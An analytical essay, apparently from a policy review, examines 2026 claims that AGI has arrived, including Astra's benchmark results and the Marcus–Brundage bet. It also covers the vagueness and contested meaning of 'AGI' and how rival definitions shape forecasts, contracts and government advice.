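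Huang's September declaration of AGI was at least his third, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had given him a test, which was whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*. He then said that Fridman had specified a billion but "didn't say forever". He imagined an app that succeeds briefly before people lose interest, and he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman had asked about running a company, so Huang passed the test only by dropping its hardest part. He didn't mention the test in September.

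TechSpot (2026) reports that on an earnings call in August, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. His claim describes narrow AI, because it covers only certain tasks.

Investors seem unconvinced, according to Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia. He told Roytburg that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the best place to look. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise them by about one point. They have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because technology companies are spending so much on data centres, but Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited a finding by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is reasonable evidence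 that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. It is weak evidence about whether AGI in Brockman's sense has arrived, since growth can lag years behind a capability and investors can be wrong.

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over the decades, though it first conceded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

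The comparison found strong results on some tests, middling results on others, and many gaps. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It scored between 57% and 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed, and Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Each score is the share of questions Astra got right, so 59% could be better or worse than a person would do.

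Nobody had tested Astra against some of the oldest proposals. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Several other proposals require a body. In the coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra is software, so it could attempt this only by controlling a robot.

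The Society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore weak support for the claim that AGI has arrived if that means Astra is AGI. If the proof is correct, it better supports the looser claim that some OpenAI system, released or not, is AGI.

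Astra's most disputed result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. It scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. Both set-ups used the same model and games but differed in what information Astra could keep from one move to the next.

Under the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote from one request to the next and had to reconstruct the rest of its reasoning from them. The other set-up, the provider adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions to fit its memory. On the games Astra solved under both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the adapter.

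ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move. Under the standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. This suggests that Astra could work out most of the games, and that under the standard set-up it mainly had trouble remembering what it had worked out.

Which score is fairer depends on the question. Live Science reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, which is a good reason to rank models by the standard score. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard set-up too, a requirement Astra doesn't yet meet.

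The comparison with people is impressive either way. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and ARC Prize set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said a full score wouldn't be proof, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age (2026) that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out much of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. Huxiu adds that Astra invents a compact notation for each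 game and then discards it, so it doesn't build up skill from one task to the next as a person would.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list he had published long before Astra. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both accepted that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The table follows the grouping that Marcus and Brundage give in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

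| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
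| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The rules sensibly exclude a set of ten separate systems, but they let developers adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. A panel of judges decides what is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so an AI doesn't fail just because nobody tried.

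The standard is much higher than it looks, however. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so an AI that reaches eight must do at least two of the last four. Even if checking proofs is one of them, the AI must still produce a book worthy of a Pulitzer, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar or a discovery worthy of a Nobel. One reader objected that such feats verge on superintelligence. The lowest group isn't entirely ordinary either, since a later amendment requires obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*. Hardly any well-educated adult would pass, although Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" tangible.

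The list is therefore more useful for a bet on rapid progress than as a test of whether AI has reached human level. Brundage stands to lose $20,000 or win $2,000 for charity, so the terms are fair only if he is about 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

Marcus counted only one or two of the bet's ten tasks as met by Astra, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a short news summary. That may be too strict, because the bet's rules count what is feasible, not just what someone has demonstrated. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are a good sign for the video-game task, and its part in the Navier–Stokes work is a good sign for checking proofs, though that task requires success on 20 papers out of 20. But even if Marcus's count is several too low, Astra is well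 short of eight.

In a first reaction, he called the model "pretty impressive" and said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance, as quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he has recommended for years. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he objected that Huang muddied the debate by announcing AGI without first defining it.

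### Older arguments for arrival

People had argued for arrival well before Astra, some of them more carefully than Huang. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made their case in 2023, when the best models still made elementary mistakes. As Musser describes it, the argument runs as follows:

1. How general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions.
2. A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but doing that well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world.
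3. A model that has mastered language can therefore attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it to do.
4. So AGI arrived with large language models, even if it wasn't very good yet.

The third step is surprising, because language doesn't work this way in people. Patients who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't separate in these models, and that the models can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

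Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than we do from far less data. Chollet makes the same point about efficiency. Agüera y Arcas can reply that the objection concerns how the model became general, not whether it is general.

A better objection is that attempting a task is very different from doing it. A child can attempt almost any question about law or medicine without being a lawyer or a doctor. If AGI means only breadth, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have been right since 2023, but an employer or a government can then learn almost nothing from their claim.

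Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, set a higher standard when he argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. That example doesn't settle the matter, because the definition in OpenAI's Charter covers "most" valuable work, and vending machines are a tiny part of it. Cotra's stronger, more general point is that models like Opus 4.5 are poor at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Both matter in nearly every occupation, so it's hard to see how the model could outperform people at most jobs, however well it does on self-contained tasks. Almost a year later, Mollick still described a newer Anthropic model as only "almost" AGI, even under a definition limited to computer work.

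AI still has difficulty running a business. Huxiu reports that an AI-managed shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests too readily. Human owners don't usually overlook the rent, though many also lose money in their first four months.

Cotra doesn't much mind if people call today's models AGI, since they are certainly fairly general and intelligent. She prefers to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs that, with their chips, power stations and robots, could keep themselves running and multiply if every human died. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Someone who says AGI is already here may find that forecast absurd, but it would be clear what they and Cotra disagree about.

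In February 2026, a comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. The best argument for this view is that we don't deny that a person has general intelligence because she can't read music or do algebra, so it seems unfair to deny it to a machine because it fails at some things. A critic can accept this and still say that the machine's gaps are of a different kind. A person who can't do algebra can usually learn some and remember it next month, whereas the models of early 2026 struggled to retain anything new.

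Some critics reject the standard altogether. Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* recommends an essay by the philosopher Edward Feser against academics who claim human-level intelligence for AI, on the grounds that it shows their definition of intelligence is too loose. Intelligence may require a kind of understanding that behaviour can't reveal. If so, no test result could count for or against a machine's intelligence, and no definition or forecast of AGI based on what a system can do could address the question.

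### Raising the bar and lowering it

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Scott Alexander's *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a well-known version of the charge. It describes a cycle in which a new AI does something amazing, and somebody, usually Gary Marcus, shows that it fails at a trivial task and says the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic finds another one.

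There is some support for the charge that people change the standard for AGI after machines meet it. For decades people took the Turing test as a strong indicator of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* When GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test, few of them announced that AGI had arrived. Musser notes that researchers also redrew the line between machine and human after programs won at chess and Go.

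In his reply, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The distinction is fair, because a model can learn the answers to a critic's published examples without gaining the ability they were meant to test. But if the problem remains, Marcus should be able to produce new examples of it. If they become steadily harder to find, he should conclude that the weakness is shrinking.

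Companies have a motive to lower the bar for AGI. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, describes how the term became central to their marketing. Forrester, a consultancy that advises businesses on technology, sets a low bar in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which describes a first stage of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester had published this description in advance, rather than adjusting it to fit Astra. But a system that works in only one domain and needs close supervision is neither general nor autonomous.

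Sometimes a test does need revising, because a system can pass it without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In 2003, the researchers Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Its scores didn't make it intelligent, because a machine's IQ score doesn't mean what a person's does. Psychologists could still use the tests for people.

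Anyone who revises a test should be able to identify the missing ability. They should also admit that the old test was wrong, and settle the new one before seeing how the next system does on it. The Turing test is a fair example. Turing liked it because a judge could ask about almost any field of human activity, and a five-minute chat leaves little time for that. A two-hour test with expert judges is therefore closer to his idea. But anyone who once said five minutes was enough and now asks for two hours should say they have changed their mind.

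The same rules allow people to make a test easier. Marcus and Brundage eased their mathematical task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. They limited it to proofs that rely on results already in computer-readable libraries, and published the change alongside the original list. Dropping the Nobel-calibre discovery would also be reasonable if the aim is to test for ordinary human ability. Huang's version of Fridman's test breaks the rules because he reinterpreted the test at the same time as he said AI had passed it.

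ARC Prize replaces its games whenever AI masters them. It says so in advance, so nobody can accuse it of cheating, but it expects to keep finding tasks that people can do and AI can't. Under this approach, no single score can show that AGI has arrived. The evidence would come when the designers tried to write another such test and couldn't.

People who define AGI differently would keep arguing about whether it had arrived no matter what the machines could do, just as they disagree about which year a child became an adult. The continuing dispute therefore doesn't show that AGI has yet to arrive, although Huxiu argues that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold.

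### When a declaration had legal force

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to settle whether AGI had arrived, because their contract gave its arrival legal consequences. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology, and some of those rights depended on AGI not having arrived. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an incentive to dispute the claim.

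A vague definition was no use for this purpose, so the companies, according to press reports, defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than whether a system can do "most economically valuable work". But a very popular narrow product could reach the figure, while a brilliant system might never reach it if competitors drove its price down to cost. "Capable of" is also open to argument, because until OpenAI had earned the $100 billion, both sides would be relying on projections. At a 10% profit margin, earning that much would take $1 trillion in sales.

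In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed the conflict of interest, since neither company could decide the matter alone, but the agreement didn't specify what the experts should look for. They would have had to choose among disputed definitions of AGI, and a great deal of money would have depended on their choice.

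The panel never had to rule on Astra. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal announcement of AGI would have sent OpenAI's evidence to the panel. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 the companies had replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, so their obligations now end on a set date. Brockman could therefore tell reporters "we're there" without affecting the contract.

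## What "close" means when the term is vague

People argue about whether AGI is close, but "close" is almost as vague as "AGI". It can mean that AGI is only a few years away, that today's AI lacks only a few of the abilities it would need to be AGI, or that developers already know how to build AGI and just have to do the work. It can also mean that AI is about to change the world as much as people expect AGI to.

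### Close in one sense and far in another

Suppose an AI can do everything a skilled adult can except remember what it learned last week, and researchers will need 20 years to fix this. AGI is then close in abilities but far away in years. The reverse can also happen. Suppose AI lacks half the abilities it needs and nobody yet knows how to supply them. AGI may still be only months away if somebody discovers a method next spring that supplies them all at once.

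In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagined a far more skilled successor to o3, an OpenAI model that searched the web and used tools as it reasoned. The successor would have the same design but could find any page it needed and run any program it found, so it would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. Building it would take engineering and more training but no scientific breakthrough. It still couldn't pick up new skills from experience, because nobody had worked out how to make an AI that does. Whether developers "know how to build AGI" therefore depends partly on whether the definition requires learning on the job.

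AGI could also be years away even if developers already know how to build it. If today's methods would produce AGI given a million times as much computing power, and available computing power grew fourfold a year, developers would have to wait about ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will be much harder to recognise than the atomic bomb was, and much slower to have an effect. Everyone who saw the first bomb test in July 1945 knew that it had worked, and the war was over within weeks. People who expect AGI to change the world at once may be thinking of the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will probably have transformative effects long before it resembles a human in every respect. If so, large effects could be close while AGI, on a strict definition, is still far away.

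Many claims about AGI being close or far use only one of these senses. Mollick described a model's abilities when he wrote that it "almost" matched most experts at computer work, but he gave no date. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years but lists unsolved problems, so he thinks it is close in time although the method is incomplete. Karpathy considered the remaining problems solvable but expected them to take a decade. LeCun denies that language models are the right method, but he could consistently expect them to have large effects.

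### From a laboratory to the labour market

Sarma and colleagues pointed out that forecasting AGI by 2030 is compatible with forecasting no major effect on jobs before 2045, because a capability can exist for years before it is widely deployed and then measurably changes society.

In a hypothetical case, one company has AGI in 2030 and starts selling it in 2032, and by 2035 customers use it for 1% of all paid work. If that share doubles every three years, it reaches 10% in 2045, and anyone who counts 10% as the start of a major effect can accept both forecasts. If it doubles every year instead, it reaches 10% in 2038, and the economist is wrong by about seven years.

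The two forecasts are therefore compatible only if AI spreads fairly slowly, and people disagree about that too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades, because companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and laws and customs have to adapt. Sarma and colleagues reply that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. This seems right for some of the obstacles, since much of the work of introducing AI is office work. An AI that could do any office job could write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft the new procedures and teach the staff to follow them, but it couldn't pass a law or make a hospital's board trust it.

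Governments need to know which stage they are preparing for. Sarma and colleagues say that safety and security measures should be based on capabilities, because a dangerous AI can do harm before it is widely available. Labour and education policies can respond to measured changes in the economy, which come later and leave more time to adjust. The earliest stage may be hard to date, though, because the broad abilities that matter most are difficult to verify in a laboratory. If AGI existed in 2030, outsiders might not find out until they saw its effects in 2033.

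### Several meanings, blurred edges and rival interests

The word "AGI" is ambiguous, vague and contested, and each problem needs a different remedy.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean anybody's son or daughter or only a young one. A speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant, but if she doesn't, a bad argument can look sound. Suppose someone argues that Legg gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and AGI can do every job, so there is a 65% chance that machines will be able to do every job before 2028. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "AGI" means minimal AGI in the first premise and something much harder to achieve in the second.

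Speakers may never have chosen between the meanings. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field asks whether people before Newton used "heavier than" to mean having more mass or having more weight. In everyday life, objects with more mass also weigh more, so speakers had no reason to choose. People who discussed AGI in 2005 were in a similar position. Many assumed that a machine able to do human work would also learn as people do, so they didn't need to say which ability made it AGI until machines began to do one without the other.

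A vague word has borderline cases. Even if everyone agrees that "child" means a young person, there is no exact day on which childhood ends. A speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning she intended, but this doesn't work for vagueness. If she says she will count everyone under 18 as a child, she is proposing a sharper term, and other people may prefer a different one. The encyclopedia suggests judging such proposals by how simple and useful they are and how much of the old usage they preserve. A definition of AGI that included pocket calculators would preserve too little of the old usage.

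Some cases are doubtful because evidence is missing, not because the definition is vague. If a definition names a test that nobody has given to Astra, giving it the test will remove the doubt. But if the definition requires "a wide range of tasks" and Astra can do a fairly wide range, no experiment will settle whether that is wide enough.

The difference affects what people should believe. If Brockman learns that other people use "AGI" for something harder to achieve than he does, he can still say that AGI is here, because he meant AGI in his own sense. If he learns instead that Astra is a borderline case of AGI in his own sense, he should replace the claim with a weaker one. Brockman has called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", so he may well be in the second position.

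A word is contested when rivals have a stake in how people use it. Aguilera Briones borrows the idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described concepts in politics, art and morality that competent users keep disputing however much evidence they share, partly because applying the word also expresses a value judgement, as calling something "art" often does. "Intelligence" also carries a value judgement, and the people who argue about AGI know that its meaning is disputed and use the dispute to their advantage. Aguilera Briones claims only that AGI meets enough of Gallie's conditions to predict that more capable AI won't end the argument by itself.

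Whoever defines AGI also determines when anyone can say it has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who can revise it. A company's definition may be good, but it deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

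Disputes over what a term means can end if people accept somebody's authority to settle them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some astronomers still object to it, but textbooks use it. AI researchers have no body with that kind of authority, and far more money depends on how AGI is defined.

### True on every reasonable definition

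Under supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, definitely false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A newborn baby is a child" is definitely true, while "A 15-year-old is a child" may be neither. "A 15-year-old either is a child or isn't" is still definitely true, since it holds wherever one draws the line.

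To apply this to "AGI by 2030", suppose there are three reasonable definitions:

- **Loose:** an AI that can attempt almost any task put to it in words;
- **Middle:** an AI that does most non-physical paid work at least as well as the median worker;
- **Strict:** an AI that does every paid job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Any AI that meets a stricter definition of AGI also meets the looser ones. A forecaster gives the loosest of three definitions a 100% chance of being met by the end of 2030, because AI already meets it. They give the middle definition a 50% chance and the strictest a 10% chance.

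| Definitions met by the end of 2030 | Chance | Verdict on "AGI by 2030" | Verdict if the loose definition is unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose only | 50% | Neither | Definitely false |
| Loose and middle | 40% | Neither | Neither |
| All three | 10% | Definitely true | Definitely true |

She therefore gives a 10% chance that "AGI by 2030" will turn out definitely true. It can't turn out definitely false, because the loose definition has already been met. The remaining 90% is the chance that people will still be arguing about it in 2031, each using a reasonable definition.

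The verdicts depend on which definitions count as reasonable, and "reasonable" is vague too. Someone who thinks AGI must at least be good at its tasks will reject the loose definition, so "AGI by 2030" can turn out definitely false. If they instead think AGI needn't include physical work, they will reject the strict definition, and the statement has a 50% chance of being definitely true. The theory doesn't determine who is right, but it shows that people need to argue about which definitions are reasonable.

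According to the encyclopedia, one objection to using the theory for words with several meanings is that a sentence may not be true before anyone has clarified it, even if it would be true however someone clarified it. This matters to logicians but not much to people making plans, who can prepare for an event that will happen on every definition without asking which one the speaker meant.

### One set of facts and two forecasts

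Most people who forecast AGI give a single probability rather than one for each of the three definitions. They therefore have to decide, perhaps without noticing, how much weight each definition deserves. Two people who accept the chances above can give different probabilities if one leans towards the looser definitions and the other towards the strict one.

| Definition | Chance by 2030 | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
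|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Strict | 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Combined chance of "AGI by 2030" | | 48% | 28.5% |

The first person's figure is 0.2 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 48%. The second person gets 28.5% in the same way. They seem to disagree by almost 20 percentage points, although they agree completely about what AI will be able to do.

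Agreement can be just as misleading. A third person might give the middle definition a chance of only 15%, while accepting the other two chances. If her weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, she also arrives at 48%. She and the first person would report the same forecast, although the first person's probability that AI will handle most office work by 2030 is more than three times hers.

A forecast can also change because the weights change, even without any news about AI. If the second person hears more people use "AGI" loosely and adopts the first person's weights, her forecast rises from 28.5% to 48%. She has learned only how people use the term, but a newspaper could report that she now thinks AGI is much more likely by 2030. The weights also affect how much she changes her forecast when there is news about AI. A breakthrough in robotics that raised the chance of meeting the strict definition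 from 10% to 20% would add six points to her original forecast but only three to the first person's.

A single percentage may also refer to either how likely AGI is or how nearly an AI will qualify as AGI. One forecaster may say "50%" because she thinks AI is equally likely to stall or to become far better than people. Another may say "50%" because he is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that half deserves the name. A government would prepare for two very different futures if it believed the first forecaster, but for a single future between them if it believed the second. Brockman's "70 to 80% there" was a claim about progress, not a probability.

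All of this confusion disappears if forecasters publish the probability for each definition and leave readers to choose the weights.

### Whether a vague forecast means anything

Some sceptics draw a stronger conclusion, which is that forecasts of AGI are meaningless. Their argument can run as follows:

1. A forecast is meaningful only if people could later tell whether it had come true.
2. "AGI" has no agreed boundary.
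3. If a word has no agreed boundary, people can't tell whether it applies.
4. Therefore people couldn't tell whether "AGI by 2030" had come true, and the forecast is meaningless.

The second premise is true, but the first is too strong as a claim about meaning. "Somebody will secretly burn the only copy of this letter" makes sense even if nobody could find out whether it happened. The first premise is more reasonable as a requirement for forecasts that people want to score or plan around, so the argument is still worth considering in that form.

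The third premise is false. "Child" has no agreed boundary either, but everyone can tell that a centenarian isn't one. Likewise, everyone could tell that AGI had arrived if machines did every job better and more cheaply than people and learned new ones as quickly. A forecast of AGI by some date therefore has a meaning, because it rules out some futures.

A forecast of "AGI by 2030" may not mean much. With all three definitions in play, there is a 90% chance that nobody will be able to settle whether it came true. Rejecting the loose definition cuts this to 40%. The argument that vague forecasts are meaningless therefore fails as a general rule, but it is nearly right about forecasts that somebody could defend whatever happens. Altman's prediction that OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI is one of these, at least for anyone who wants to know what the system will do.

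Vague forecasts can also be informative when compared with one another. Hassabis has kept roughly the same idea of AGI while shortening his estimate from 5–10 years to 2–3 years. That is good evidence that he now expects faster progress, even though he has not given an exact test that anyone could run soon.

### What an exact definition leaves unsettled

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. They find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their conclusion is a judgement based on published work, and it doesn't show how much disagreement would remain if everyone used one definition.

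The best evidence that experts disagree about more than definitions comes from questions that hardly depend on them. The Millennium Prize problems are a short list of famous mathematics problems, and experts can check a proposed solution. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Different definitions of "general" or "intelligence" could not explain that gap. In a separate forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

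Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three disputed questions: whether today's methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve once it helps with research. A clear definition of AGI won't settle any of these, but it can show which ones matter to a given forecast. For instance, how quickly AI spreads has little effect on when a laboratory first builds a system that passes a set of tests.

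Even their own report slips between two of the meanings of high-level machine intelligence, and attaches AI Impacts' date of 2047 to both.

### How definitions changed the advice

The RAND Corporation, the research organisation that published this review, has also studied how people respond to claims about AGI. It runs exercises in which participants advise the US president during an imagined crisis. Girven, describing the programme for RAND, says each session lasts two hours and the team had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a session.

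*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold it said represented AGI, and that it wanted direct government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked them what the president should do.

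The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

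If AGI means a system that does office work as well as the median employee, a rival who gets it a year early gains a year of cheaper office work. If it means a system that can take over AI research, a year might be enough to build a lead so large that nobody could catch up. An adviser who hears "AGI within 12 months" could reasonably recommend patience under the first definition and an emergency programme under the second.

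The exercises are only moderate evidence that definitions cause the difference, because the participants came with their own definitions. Someone who already favoured confronting China may have been inclined to think of AGI as a decisive weapon. RAND could test this by giving half the groups one written definition and half another, and comparing their advice. The sessions still show that experienced people can discuss an emergency for two hours while picturing different events.

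The participants also had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese programme and the company's request were true. A definition would help only if the government had people who could test the company's system against it.

### The cloud from a distance and from inside

The vagueness of "AGI" caused less trouble when AGI was far away. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes the concept as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points, which looks small from a distance. In the early 2000s, people could use "AGI" to show they were interested in something much more general than a spam filter, and the details didn't matter. Toner thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall far short of other people's. The term alone no longer makes clear what a speaker means.

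The same thing happens on a long drive. Someone driving from New York to "the Bay Area" can know which roads to take for several days, but once she gets near, she has to decide whether she is going to San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose.

The vagueness of "AGI" matters more when AGI is expected sooner. Suppose the most demanding definition will be met 15 years after the easiest one. If the easiest is 60 years away, the definitions span 60 to 75 years from now. The 15-year gap is a quarter of the wait, and hardly anyone would plan differently for the two dates. If the easiest is three years away, the definitions span three to 18 years from now, and the gap is five times the wait. A student starting a four-year degree now would graduate a year after AGI by the easiest definition and 14 years before it by the most demanding one.

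Long-range forecasts also have larger errors from other sources. Someone forecasting 60 years ahead may easily be wrong by 30 years about the pace of research, which makes a 15-year difference between definitions seem minor. Someone forecasting three years ahead is likely to be wrong about the pace by much less, so the choice of definition can become the largest source of uncertainty.

The calculation assumes that the spread stays the same as AGI gets closer, but it might shrink. If AI research sped up so much that every definition was met within a year of the easiest, the ratio from three years away would be only a third. Toner gives a reason to expect a wide spread, which is that AI's abilities are so uneven that it could meet some definitions long before others. If it improved smoothly, like a child growing up, it would meet most of them at about the same time. Evidence of a very rapid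 feedback loop would weaken her argument, while evidence that some abilities, such as lasting memory or physical skill, are lagging far behind the rest would strengthen it.

### Dropping the word or keeping it

Toner thinks it is time to stop using the term "AGI". She says people mostly use it either to predict that AI will bring a sudden change or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For predictions of sudden change, she recommends naming the milestone and explaining why it matters. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, and an AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment. She also mentions AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Using one term for all of these obscures the fact that they could arrive in any order and call for entirely different preparations.

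For the second purpose, Toner suggests saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if a single word is needed. Superintelligence is also vague, but she thinks it is still far enough away for the term to be useful. One reader replied that people had already begun to stretch that term. This seems likely to continue, because the pressures that made "AGI" vague apply equally to any word that makes a product sound important.

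Policy specialists have made similar proposals. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on AGI found benchmark-based definitions poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Sarma and colleagues keep the term "AGI" but tie plans to observable triggers. In one example, once AI has automated more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes a long timeline.

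Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that a company's declaration of AGI should change nobody's plans, whatever definition the company uses. They are right that the announcement itself adds little to what tests and customers can reveal. But a system that met a demanding definition would be important news even if most businesses needed years to use it, because criminals and armies might need much less time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can improve itself, and point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this.

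There are still reasons to keep the word "AGI". Surveys and forecasting sites have asked about AGI or similar events for years, and changing the questions would make the answers harder to compare. Companies will keep naming AGI as their goal, and critics need to be able to discuss what they say. Toner also acknowledges a problem with more precise phrases, quoting Cotra's complaint that expressions such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and still mean different things to different readers. Cotra's solution, which Toner shares, is to describe vivid events. "Civilisation's energy output is growing tenfold every year" is hard to misunderstand, but waiting for it to come true would leave far too little time to prepare.

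"AGI" is clear enough to name a subject, but laws, contracts and forecasts should replace it with a capability that somebody can check. Similarly, a doctor can give a talk on health in middle age without saying when it begins, but a pension scheme has to specify an age. Some policymakers prefer to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, because it is easier to observe than ability. Sarma and colleagues consider this a useful but crude supplement, since the same amount of computing can produce systems of very different ability, and a developer can stay just below the threshold.
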